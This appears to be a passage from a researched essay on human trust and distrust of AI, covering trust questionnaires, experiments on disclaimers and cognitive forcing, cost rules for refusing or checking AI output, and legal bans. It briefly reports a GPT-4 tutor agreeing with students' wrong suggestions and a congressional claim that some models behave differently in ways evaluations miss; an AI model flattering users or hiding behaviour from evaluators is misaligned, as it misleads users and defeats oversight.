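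The two-factor model still misses the cut-off for RMSEA by a wide margin, so the answers contain some pattern that two factors do not explain, perhaps a third factor or a few items that nearly repeat each other. Researchers often tolerate such a miss. *The persuasive power of large language models*, a 2026 experiment on whether a chatbot's supposed nationality affects its influence, kept a two-factor model of trust in AI with an RMSEA of .106. It rejected a third factor because that factor correlated at .966 with one of the others, which meant the two measured almost the same thing. By that standard, a correlation of −.70 is weak enough to allow two factors. But Scharowski and colleagues compared only the one-factor and two-factor models, so they showed that two factors are better than one but did not establish that two is the right number.

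A correlation of −.70 also doesn't show whether trust and distrust are two separate scales or one scale with a neutral middle. It falls in the range Verhoest and colleagues expect from the neutral-middle model, and in the example of the eleven imaginary chatbot users, a single attitude produced a weaker correlation.

The effect of the videos themselves looks very much like a single scale:

| System | Fall in trust when it failed | Rise in distrust when it failed |
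|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.57 points | 2.50 points |
| Car | 2.04 points | 2.05 points |

The changes in trust and distrust are large for a seven-point scale, and they are almost exactly equal and opposite. The evidence for a second factor must therefore come from differences among people who watched the same video. The published averages and spreads imply that, within a video, trust and distrust correlated at only about −.46. Viewers could have combined trust and distrust in different ways, or the correlation could reflect different habits in filling in questionnaires.

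### Could the wording create the second factor?

All the distrust items on the questionnaire are negative statements about the system, and all the trust items are positive. The second factor might therefore reflect how the items are worded rather than a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They note that questionnaires on usability and website appearance have split into two factors in the same way, and that other researchers advised against treating those factors as distinct because no theory supported the distinction.

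A small number of careless readers can greatly weaken the correlation between trust and distrust scores. Given the reliability of the two scores, random error alone would weaken a perfect correlation of −1 to about −.91. If everyone had a single attitude but about 12% of respondents answered the distrust items as though they were praise, the correlation would weaken the rest of the way to −.70.

This study seems unlikely to have had that many careless readers. Participants had to pass two attention checks, and most of the distrust items are not simple negations. A reader can easily overlook the "not" in "not reliable" but is less likely to misread "deceptive". However, the wording also means that the two sets of items may separate opinions about competence from opinions about honesty. For example, a chatbot that treats 50 as bigger than 5,000 is unreliable without being deceptive. Mayer and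 colleagues' model already covers both competence and honesty under trust.

Some people also tend to give high ratings, or low ones, to whatever they are asked. This habit could explain another result that Scharowski and colleagues offer in support of two constructs. Trust correlated at .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative feelings, while distrust correlated at −.17 and .46. If distrust were just trust reversed, trust and distrust should correlate equally strongly with each kind of feeling, but in opposite directions. But rating everything high or low pushes all four correlations upwards, and a push of about .1 would account for most of the difference in strength.

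Scharowski and colleagues reply that theory gives a good reason to distinguish trust from distrust, but not to distinguish the factors in the usability questionnaires. This is a reason to look for two attitudes, but it doesn't show that the attitudes produced the pattern. Scharowski and colleagues accept that their study doesn't settle the question.

Repeating the study with the same questionnaire would not help much, because if its wording creates the second factor, it would do so every time. Spain and colleagues had already found two factors when they tested the questionnaire on automation, and so had Perrig and colleagues with an AI system that valued property. A better questionnaire would include both positive and negative sentences about trust, such as the negative "I have no confidence in the AI", and about distrust, such as the positive "I feel safe leaving the AI unwatched". The case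 for two factors would be much stronger if the items grouped by attitude, and would fail if they grouped by positive or negative wording.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) developed a new questionnaire, based partly on interviews, and checked its factors on a second sample. It then grouped users with similar answers statistically and found distinct profiles that combined views of a system's competence, emotional trust and perceived risk. These profiles support separate scales for trust and distrust only if perceived risk amounts to distrust. Seeing a risk doesn't necessarily mean distrusting the system, since most definitions of trust assume that the truster sees a risk and is willing to take it.

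*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) analyses Reddit discussions and starts from the premise that trust and distrust are distinct. The researchers looked for six aspects of trust and seven of distrust. Six of the distrust aspects are opposites of the trust aspects, such as unreliability for reliability and dishonesty for integrity, and the seventh, deception, has no counterpart of its own. These categories can show which complaints are common, but they cannot test the premise, because someone who thinks trust and distrust are two ends of one scale could use nearly the same categories.

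The evidence weakens the strict one-scale model, because people can lack both trust and distrust, and scores for the two are usually not perfect opposites. It is less certain that people can also have high levels of both towards the same thing. Verhoest and colleagues' survey suggests that they can, the evidence from council employees suggests that they rarely do, and the AI experiment is inconclusive.

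### Why the design question is separate

Suppose one in a thousand of the coding assistant's deletion commands is wrong, and a wrong deletion costs the company £50,000. The expected loss is £50 per command. If a colleague's review costs £5 and catches half of the wrong commands, it saves an average of £25 per command and is worth having. If one in a hundred of the assistant's formatting changes is wrong and each error costs £1 to fix, reviewing those changes at £5 each would waste money. These calculations don't depend on the programmer's state of mind, so people should get the same answers whether they think trust and distrust lie on one scale or two.

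Someone can therefore share Schoorman, Mayer and Davis's view of distrust and still favour the approval rule. Believing in separate scales for trust and distrust is also compatible with opposing a verification gate because it costs too much or because reviewers are expected to approve everything.

The two-scale view can lead to scepticism about formal rules. Sitkin and Roth thought distrust comes from a conflict of values, so they argued that legalistic measures might help restore trust but would not remedy distrust. But this is a claim about how people feel, and a rule that fails to reassure a suspicious customer may still prevent the harm she fears.

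Van de Walle and Six also treat trust and distrust as separate constructs, but they are more favourable to controls. They reject an assumption they find in much political theory, that anyone who imposes a control must distrust the person it applies to. They draw on Lindenberg's idea of a legitimate distrust situation, in which keeping a promise would plainly go against the interests of whoever made it. Any reasonable observer would want a safeguard in that situation, so asking for one is not an insult. The health insurer that gains from high risk estimates is in much the same position, and an outside audit of its premiums would be reasonable even if its customers thought well of it.

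Whether trust and distrust form one scale or two matters more to a designer who wants to change how users feel. If they form one scale, a warning about a research tool's citations may put lawyers off the tool altogether.

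## Does it help to make users distrustful?

Researchers can test whether a warning makes users check an AI system's output or only makes them less willing to use the system, by comparing how often people accept correct and incorrect output with and without the warning. They have tested written disclaimers, instructions to be sceptical, and interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer. Users can still accept any answer they like, so these measures work only if they change users' judgement.

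Warnings also need to change users' reliance selectively. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. A warning that makes users reject an extra 10% of the wrong answers prevents one error in every 100 answers. If it also makes them reject just over 1% more of the right answers, the benefit is gone. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the benefit is gone if they reject about 0.1% more of the right answers. General warnings therefore become harder to justify as systems improve, unless the remaining errors do much more harm.

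### Why distrust might help

Distrustful people seem to do better than trusting ones in unusual environments. *The value of distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2008) suggests that this is because they avoid routine strategies, which a deceiver could easily anticipate. In a 2004 experiment, the same three psychologists found that distrust also brings opposites to mind. People normally recognise the word "transitory" faster after seeing "temporary", but those the experimenters had made distrustful recognised it faster after "permanent".

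Thinking of the opposite is useful for testing an idea. Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz, in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, used a puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. In the usual version, they learn that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule, and they propose other sets to test. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try sets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These always fit the real rule too, because it is only that the numbers go up. Someone who tries 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit that guess, discovers that the guess was too narrow. People with little general trust in others were more likely to test their guesses this way. A programmer with the same habit would try the inputs most likely to break code an AI assistant wrote for her.

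But people who feel generally distrustful do not always distrust the source that deserves it. *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making* reports that people who expected a source of information to harm them declined to decide more often, and were more accurate, than people who expected it to help. In another experiment, participants who had first recalled an occasion when they felt distrust were more willing to take advice than those who had recalled feeling trust. Perhaps they had come to doubt their own judgement as well. A designer who makes users generally distrustful could therefore lead them to follow the system more.

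Distrust also makes people reject what is true. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) reports that Mayo therefore recommends an "evaluative mindset" instead of distrust, in which a person pauses before either accepting or rejecting a claim. If she is right, distrust is useful because it makes people pause, but expecting harm does not reliably make them do so.

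### An instruction to stay sceptical

None of the research above involved AI. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps them use an AI system that makes mistakes. They ran two experiments in a laboratory with 61 students and two online with 70 people. In each setting, participants tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated images in one experiment and sorted abstract shapes into two types in the other. The sorting rules concerned colour, curvature and proportions, and participants had to learn them from examples.

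Everyone first sorted 216 images alone. In a second session, they sorted images from the same set with what they believed was advice from an AI system. Peters and Scharlau had made up the advice to control its accuracy. It was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images. Over the next three blocks its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, and for the last three it returned to 90%. The three best performers in each setting won a bonus, which in the laboratory was €40.

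All participants learned that the AI had done very well in a test but might still make errors. The researchers told one group simply to use its classifications. They told the other group that some errors can be obvious to people and that intuition is a useful guide to the rest, and asked them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. Laboratory participants heard the instruction and then read it, and online participants had to summarise it in their own words.

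To score performance, Peters and Scharlau used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. For the photographs, it compares the share of fakes that a person calls fake (her hit rate) with the share of real photographs that she wrongly calls fake (her false-alarm rate). The method converts each share into a position on the normal curve, written z, which is 0 for a share of 50%, 1 for about 84% and −1 for about 16%. Then

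d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Someone who guesses at random has a d′ of 0. Someone who calls 84% of the fakes and 16% of the real photographs fake has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A more suspicious person might call 93% of the fakes fake, but also 31% of the real photographs. Her d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5), which is also 2. She catches more fakes only because she says "fake" more often, and she is no better at telling fakes from real photographs.

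Participants' d′ was on average 0.89 higher with advice than without it under the neutral instruction and 0.85 higher under the sceptical one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The sceptical instruction's only detectable effect was to shrink the gains from correct advice by 0.13. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.6 to 0.7 in both groups. The sceptical instruction appeared to reduce this loss by 0.07, but the true reduction could easily be zero.

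The instruction also didn't change how often people agreed with the advice. The data were about 14 times more likely if the instruction had no effect than if it had one. Results varied between the four experiments. Sceptical participants did better with the shapes in the laboratory but worse with the same kind of shapes online.

Participants became distrustful without being told to. After the advice's accuracy fell to 45%, they reported less trust and more distrust, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite directions, but its results are clear.) Yet their performance recovered fully and they reported using the advice as much as at the start, so they evidently kept relying on advice they trusted less.

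People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice, but they also gained less from correct advice. In these experiments, distrust therefore seems to have led people to use less advice of every kind, whereas Peters and Visser had hoped it would make them selectively wary.

The experiments' main limit is that nobody checked whether participants could recognise wrong advice. Participants were told to look for errors but not what the errors looked like. The stakes were also low, and few participants had relevant expertise. Peters (2025), in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that includes the study, suggests another possible explanation. Both groups saw the same advice succeed and fail over 216 images, and that experience may have mattered more than one instruction at the start. Peters recommends testing repeated warnings, given either at random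 or just before an error.

### Whether errors attract attention

An instruction to be sceptical would be more likely to work if wrong output drew users' attention. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau looked for this effect in 51 students. Each student saw two shapes, imagined that an AI had classified them, and judged which shape flickered first. People tend to notice a flicker sooner in whatever they are attending to, so the students' answers show how they divided their attention.

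When one classification was right and the other wrong, the wrongly classified shape received 50% of the attention, as it would have if the error made no difference. When both were wrong, students seemed to process the flickers slightly more slowly, at about 106 a second instead of 112. The evidence for this slowdown was weak, and the slowdown was not linked to how well a student judged the classifications.

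On a quarter of the trials, students could also ask to see a shape again later before judging it. This option is close to the pause that Mayo recommends, but only 12 students used it, most of them rarely. The study gave them little incentive to use it, and its shapes are very different from medical images or legal documents. Still, the result suggests that offering people a chance to reflect may not be enough.

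### Disclaimers in every answer

Peters and Scharlau's participants received their instruction once, before they started. Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes, which might have a stronger effect than a single instruction.

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested such a reminder on 199 students in a university database course. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answers with help from a tutor built on the language model GPT-4. For half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it. The tutor gave poor help with this question, partly because language models tend to agree with whatever a student suggests. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it but became more confident in their answers.

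Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, while students who didn't see it lost 0.14. If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. Other researchers cite the study as showing that disclaimers reduce over-reliance, which slightly overstates the evidence. The study also didn't separately measure how students treated good advice, so it could not show whether the disclaimer put them off it.

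Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both errors. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong. A quarter of the participants saw plain advice, and the others saw one of three altered versions:

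- a disclaimer at the end, asking them to verify the information;
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability;
- an argument for the answer that never stated the answer itself.

The table gives results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a participant's own answer differed from the advice. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates. In the d′ column, a hit is following good advice and a false alarm is following bad advice.

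| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | d′ | Good decisions in 100 if half the advice is right | Good decisions in 100 if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | 55 | 64 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | 64 | 70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 57 | 53 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting made people resist more bad advice, but it hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. When advice is right half the time, the extra caution helps slightly. If people reacted the same way to advice that was right 90% of the time, both highlighting and withholding the answer would leave them worse off than plain advice. These calculations are rough because the drops in how often people followed good advice were not statistically significant. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface for tracing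 a chatbot's claims to their sources, also cites a laboratory study in which highlighting did help users catch errors.

The disclaimer did best and was the only version to significantly improve the balance between the two errors (p = .04). This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so people could not use it to tell which advice was wrong. It may have prompted them to reread the argument, which can reveal a flaw in a logic question but not in an estimate of hidden jellybeans. That would explain why the disclaimer did not improve the balance in the jar task. But the result may also be luck, because each person answered only two logic questions and the researchers made many comparisons.

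Bo and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that any benefit could fade once users have seen the same sentence hundreds of times. Some people may not read a disclaimer as a warning. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey of 52 people, found that some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of the system's honesty, and that its placement made no significant difference to its reported influence.

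A warning can be more informative if it varies with the answer. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, in which people generally overestimated how accurate language models were. Adding expressions of uncertainty to the answers helped people judge their accuracy better. Users can learn from such phrases which answers to doubt, but only if the model sounds less certain when it is less reliable.

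### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice. An interface might require users to answer before they see the advice, make them wait for it, or leave them to work out the recommendation from hints. The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results: cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people rated the designs as less useful than interfaces that let them act quickly.

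Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment applied the idea to a language model by withholding the answer. In the jar task, the advice explained how to estimate the contents but left out the final calculation. If any movement towards the suggested number counts as following the advice, participants resisted bad advice 43% of the time, compared with 15% for plain advice. They also followed good advice less often, 67% instead of 91%, and took much longer.

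The extra work seems to have discouraged some people from using the advice at all. By multiplying two numbers, users learn what the system recommends, but not whether its assumptions about the jar are sound. Forced effort can improve judgement only if users spend it examining the answer. An interface might encourage this by asking them to measure the jar or count one layer of beans themselves.

Everyone in the experiment, including the people who saw plain advice, had to answer alone first, which is already a mild form of cognitive forcing. They still used the advice poorly. Their accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the system had it. Their confidence also rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones, so answering first had not taught them to notice when they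 were making a mistake.

Islam and colleagues also regard the mandatory checkpoints in CoSLR, their AI system for literature reviews, as cognitive forcing. Of 63 test users, 22 would accept its output unchecked, 22 were neutral, and only 19 expressed low trust in unchecked output. Users who were more willing to accept unchecked output also tended to expect the system to save them more time (a correlation of 0.30). Among self-described researchers, 30% would accept unchecked output, compared with 43.5% of the rest, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real.

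Without a comparison group, we cannot tell from these answers whether the checkpoints made people more or less careful. But a third of the users were not convinced that the output needed checking, even though they had to stop and confirm each stage. One reason may be that users can pass a checkpoint with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest asking users to open a cited source or check particular claims against the evidence at the stages where an error would do the most harm. They have not tested this, but it would at least make users look where an error could be found.

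### Looking in the wrong place

Even users who intend to check an AI's answer may rely on a check that does not reveal its errors. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students knew that chatbots invent things and said they would need to check anything with real consequences. But when an answer came with citations, the links alone usually convinced them, and most saw no need to click through.

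One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured by a link that seemed to come from the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked her what the site was about, she found that it described "Sage and Thyme", a training course on how to talk to someone in distress. She had accepted the claim because it sounded logical, but now she began to wonder whether it was true.

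Students who did check facts often used a search engine, and Copilot bases its answers on search results. A second search can expose an invented claim, but it may repeat an error that is common on the web. Seymour and colleagues still suggest a button that opens the user's question in a search engine, because people would be more likely to check if it took only one click.

Other evidence is more favorable to citations. *PaperTrail* describes research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that users could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. This is compatible with what Seymour and colleagues found if citations help people who read them and mislead people who only notice them. The Seymour study had no comparison group without citations, and its tasks gave students little reason to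 be careful, so it shows how citations can fail but not how often.

Suspicion can also lead readers to look for signs of AI authorship and miss false claims that lack those signs. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning experts judged summaries of research. When they were unsure whether a person or a language model had written a summary, they shifted their attention from its scientific merit to signs of AI authorship, such as robotic phrasing or the word "delve". Telling them that a model had been involved raised their trust and their ratings, perhaps because they could stop looking for clues and read the content.

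### Suspicion and the ability to spot errors

We can also use d′ to separate suspicion from skill at finding errors. Suppose the programmer rejects half of her assistant's wrong functions and 16% of the right ones. If we count rejecting a wrong function as a hit, her d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1. A general warning might make her reject 69% of the wrong functions and 31% of the right ones, which leaves her d′ at 1. If she learned what the assistant's typical mistakes look like, she might reject 84% of the wrong functions and 16% of the right ones, which would raise her d′ to 2.

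| | Wrong functions accepted | Right functions rejected | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if accepting a wrong function costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 13 | 23 | 113 |
| General warning | 6 | 25 | 31 | 85 |
| Knowledge of typical mistakes | 3 | 13 | 16 | 43 |

General suspicion therefore helps when accepting a wrong function is ten times worse than rejecting a right one, but does harm when the two errors are equally bad. Knowing the typical mistakes is better in both cases, because it lets the user reject more of the wrong functions without rejecting more of the right ones. Peters and Scharlau's experiments suggest that a single instruction may not produce even this much general suspicion, while Bo and colleagues' experiments suggest that stronger measures sometimes can.

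For example, if the programmer reads a note that the assistant's deletion commands sometimes lack the condition limiting them to one customer, she knows which line to read and can check it in seconds. A database expert might notice the missing condition without the note. Peters and Scharlau suggest that expertise may allow some people to be distrustful at the right moment. Users without that expertise depend on someone having tested the assistant and written down how it fails.

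## When should AI output be refused by default?

A programmer who knows how her AI assistant's deletion commands go wrong can check the right line in seconds. For many kinds of output nobody has that knowledge, and an organisation has to decide whether to accept all output of that kind, have someone check it first, or refuse it. The best choice depends mainly on how often the output is right, how much harm an error does, and how good the checks are.

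### A rule for three options

Suppose the assistant writes scripts that update customer records. A correct script saves ten minutes of work, a wrong one takes more than eight hours to fix, and a colleague needs two minutes to check each script. In units of ten minutes, the gain from a correct script is G = 1, the loss from a wrong one is L = 50, and the time to check a script is c = 0.2.

The calculation needs two more numbers: p, the probability that a script is correct, and s, the catch rate of the check. It also assumes that checkers never reject a correct script. On average, a script is then worth

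- pG − (1 − p)L if the company accepts it unchecked,
- pG − (1 − p)(1 − s)L − c if a colleague checks it first,
- 0 if the company refuses it.

If checking catches 80% of errors, it is worth p − 10(1 − p) − 0.2, or 11p − 10.2, per script, which is above zero when p is above 0.927. Accepting a script unchecked is better than checking it when the errors a check would catch cost less than the check. Those errors cost an average of 0.8 × 50 × (1 − p) per script, which is less than 0.2 when p is above 0.995. The company should therefore refuse the scripts if fewer than 92.7% are correct, check them if between 92.7% and 99.5% are correct, and accept them unchecked above that.

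| Share of scripts correct | Accept | Check | Refuse | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −4.10 | −0.30 | 0 | Refuse |
| 95% | −1.55 | 0.25 | 0 | Check |
| 98% | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0 | Check |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0 | Accept |

The boundaries move a long way if the numbers change:

| Case | Refuse below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| Check catches 50% of errors | 96.9% | 99.2% |
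| Check catches 95% of errors | 77.1% | 99.6% |
| Wrong script costs 5 | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong script costs 500 | 99.2% | 99.95% |

A better check makes the refusal zone much smaller but hardly changes the point at which the company can stop checking. A check that catches less than about 20% of errors is never worth running here, so the company should accept the scripts if more than 98.0% are correct and refuse them otherwise. Overestimating the catch rate can lead the company to check and use scripts it should refuse. When 95% of scripts are correct, a company that believes its checks catch 80% of errors expects to gain a quarter of a unit per script, but it loses half a unit per script if they catch only 50%.

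Refusal is worth zero only if someone then does the work in the usual way and to the usual standard. A hospital that refuses an AI system's reading of a scan at night may have nobody to read the scan until morning. If each refusal were instead worth minus half a unit to the company, checking would be worthwhile starting at 88.2% rather than 92.7%.

Refusing a whole class also rejects a lot of good output. At 95% correct, a ban refuses 19 correct scripts for every wrong one. Over 100 scripts, it gives up 95 units of gain to avoid 250 units of loss, which is far better than accepting everything, but checking would have gained 25 units. A ban therefore has to be judged against the best alternative, not just by the good output it refuses or the losses it prevents.

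### Machines that abstain and institutions that refuse

Engineers have studied a similar choice for machines since the 1950s. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed when a machine that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and something in between for declining. The machine should decline when the probability of its most likely answer is no more than 1 minus the penalty for declining.

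If the penalty for declining is 0.2, for example, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above that threshold doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Similarly, an organisation only has to know which side of a boundary a system is on.

Without the option of checking, the three-option rule becomes Chow's rule. Compared with using a correct script, refusing it leaves the company 1 unit worse off, and using a wrong one leaves it 51 units worse off. The loss from refusing is therefore 1/51 of the loss from an error, so the threshold is 1 − 1/51, or 98.0%, the same boundary between accepting and refusing as before.

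However, Chow's rule usually uses a probability for each case, while a default rejection zone uses one for the whole class. Chow's machine can therefore answer the easy cases and decline the hard ones. An institution with a default rejection zone refuses the output however confident the model is.

An AI system that can identify its doubtful outputs can be much more useful than a ban. Suppose 80 of 100 scripts are certain to be correct and the other 20 each have a 75% chance, for an average of 95%. If the assistant declines to write the 20 doubtful ones, the company can accept the rest unchecked and gain 80 units, compared with 25 from checking all 100. But if the assistant is equally confident about every script, it declines none, and a company that relies on its confidence accepts all 100 unchecked and loses 155 units.

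Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities contain significant errors, and proposed several thresholds related to the different categories. Language models' overconfidence makes the problem worse. An organisation can still use a model's confidence, but it should first test whether the model is less accurate when its reported confidence is lower.

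### When a rule for the whole class is better

Judging each script separately can save the good output that a ban would discard, but only if people can tell which output is good. When 95% of scripts are correct, a user who decides by looking at each one does better than refusing everything only if she accepts correct scripts at more than 2.6 times the rate she accepts wrong ones. A user who accepts 60% of the correct scripts and 40% of the wrong ones has some skill, but she still loses the company 43 units per 100 scripts.

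In Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment with logic questions, people who initially disagreed with the advice later followed good advice only about 1.2 times as often as bad advice. Adding a disclaimer raised the ratio to 1.6. The participants were members of the public answering hard questions, and specialists might do much better. Still, an organisation that relies on its users' judgement should measure this ratio, because even a ratio that seems good can be far too low when errors are serious.

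A class-wide refusal also makes sense when a mistake is hard to undo, because the organisation can lift the refusal later. Suppose a company is considering building a new model into its products and thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is sound. If it is sound, the company will earn 1 unit a month from it for two years. If it is flawed, removing it will cost 300 units. Adopting the model now has an expected value of 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 300 = −8.4 units. If three months of testing would show whether the model is sound, refusing it until then is worth 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 units. But if removal cost only 10 units, adopting the model at once would be worth 20.6 units, more than waiting.

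The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party make this kind of argument about Chinese AI models in a joint report. In the foreword, the chairmen recall that American phone companies kept buying cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They think models could be worse, because people can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without saying where it came from.

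The comparison with phone equipment is persuasive about tracing but less so about removal. The foreword itself says that replacing such models can take months, whereas replacing the equipment took years. A company that reaches a model through a standard interface might be able to switch within days, but one that has retrained the model on its own data and built several products around it would find switching much harder. The case for refusing first therefore depends on how a company uses the model.

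Another reason for a class-wide rule is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand clerks each process one form, with a 5% chance of getting it wrong, they will make about 50 errors, mostly different ones. If a thousand offices instead use the same model, and there is a 5% chance that it misreads a newly introduced form, either no office makes the error or all of them make it on the same day. The average is still 50 errors, but an appeals office that can deal with 50 complaints may be overwhelmed by 1,000. Whoever sets the rule for all the offices has to weigh that danger, because a person checking one form in one office can't.

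A fixed rule may cover cases that nobody had in mind when writing it, and it can outlast the weakness that justified it. If staff think a ban is unreasonable, some may use the system secretly, and the organisation then loses both its checks and the benefit of the ban.

### Some real default rejection zones

Governments, police forces and software projects refuse some uses of AI by default, though their reasons and exceptions vary. The table includes one proposal that is not in force.

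| What the rule refuses | What can open the zone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone (GDPR, Article 22) | Necessity for a contract, a law with safeguards, or explicit consent | Law, although the EU is considering changes |
| Listed uses of AI (EU AI Act, Article 5) | Nothing for some uses, and narrow purposes with prior authorisation for live face recognition by police | Law, in application since February 2025 |
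| Arrests that rest on a face-recognition match alone (Detroit) | Independent evidence | A settlement that a court can enforce until 2028 |
| Code from a language model (NetBSD, 2024 rule) | Written approval from the project's core developers | A project's own rule, not law |
| Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Depends on any eventual law | A recommendation to Congress |

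Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing them a loan. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent, but in those cases people can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

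The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. As Laux explains, a system that recommends which students to admit falls outside the article if an employee makes the final decision. The employee may simply approve every recommendation. European data protection authorities have tried to close the gap by requiring human oversight to be meaningful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

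Under a 2024 legal settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The settlement ended a lawsuit by Robert Williams, an innocent man whom the city's police arrested in 2020 for stealing watches. Software had matched a still from a security video to his old driving licence photo, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a photo line-up.

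The ban on relying on the line-up is important because a line-up after a match is a poor check that adds no independent evidence. The software looks for faces that resemble the suspect's, so a witness is likely to choose the same face for the same reason. An employee who approves a loan decision after reading only the system's score also adds no independent evidence.

Even accurate face recognition can belong in a rejection zone when the database is large. If one unrelated face in 100,000 looks similar enough to count as a match, a search of a million faces will turn up about ten innocent people. Even if the culprit is also in the database, a randomly chosen match has only about a one in eleven chance of being the right person, which is enough to start an inquiry but far too little to justify an arrest.

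Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. It also bans some forms of social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The three-option rule doesn't explain these bans well. A perfectly accurate social score would still be illegal, because legislators objected to the practice and not just to its mistakes. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

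Article 5 also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places unless they meet several conditions. Police may use it to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in some serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. Even with authorisation, nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on the system's output. An organisation could copy this design by allowing an otherwise prohibited use only for a narrow purpose, having someone outside the team approve each use, and basing no decision on the output alone.

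Some open-source software projects refuse code by default if it came from an AI model. In 2024 the developers of NetBSD, an operating system, adopted a rule that presumes code from a language model to be "tainted" and requires written approval from the core developers before it can be added. The main worry is copyright, because a reviewer can test whether code works but usually can't tell whether the model copied it from someone else's program. The Gentoo Linux project banned AI-assisted contributions the same year, partly over copyright, but said it could reconsider if a tool without these problems appeared.

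These projects depend heavily on contributors' honesty, since reviewers often can't tell who or what wrote the code. A zone works better if people can recognise what falls inside it. The chairmen's report on Chinese models faces the same difficulty, as it finds that much of their use in the American economy is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report's 12 recommendations include a ban on these models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product. Without such a list, a supplier might break the ban unknowingly.

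The committees' best argument for refusing a whole class is their finding that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. If that is right, a government department can learn less than it would like from one model's good test result. But the committees accept that these models are cheap, easy to customise and work well, and say that the United States has no competitive alternative with downloadable weights at the price buyers want. Refusal therefore leaves many users worse off, which supports limiting the ban to places where a hidden fault would do great harm. A faulty model that takes inventory, one of the uses Smalley mentions, is much less dangerous than one that helps to run a power grid.

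### Who has to prove what

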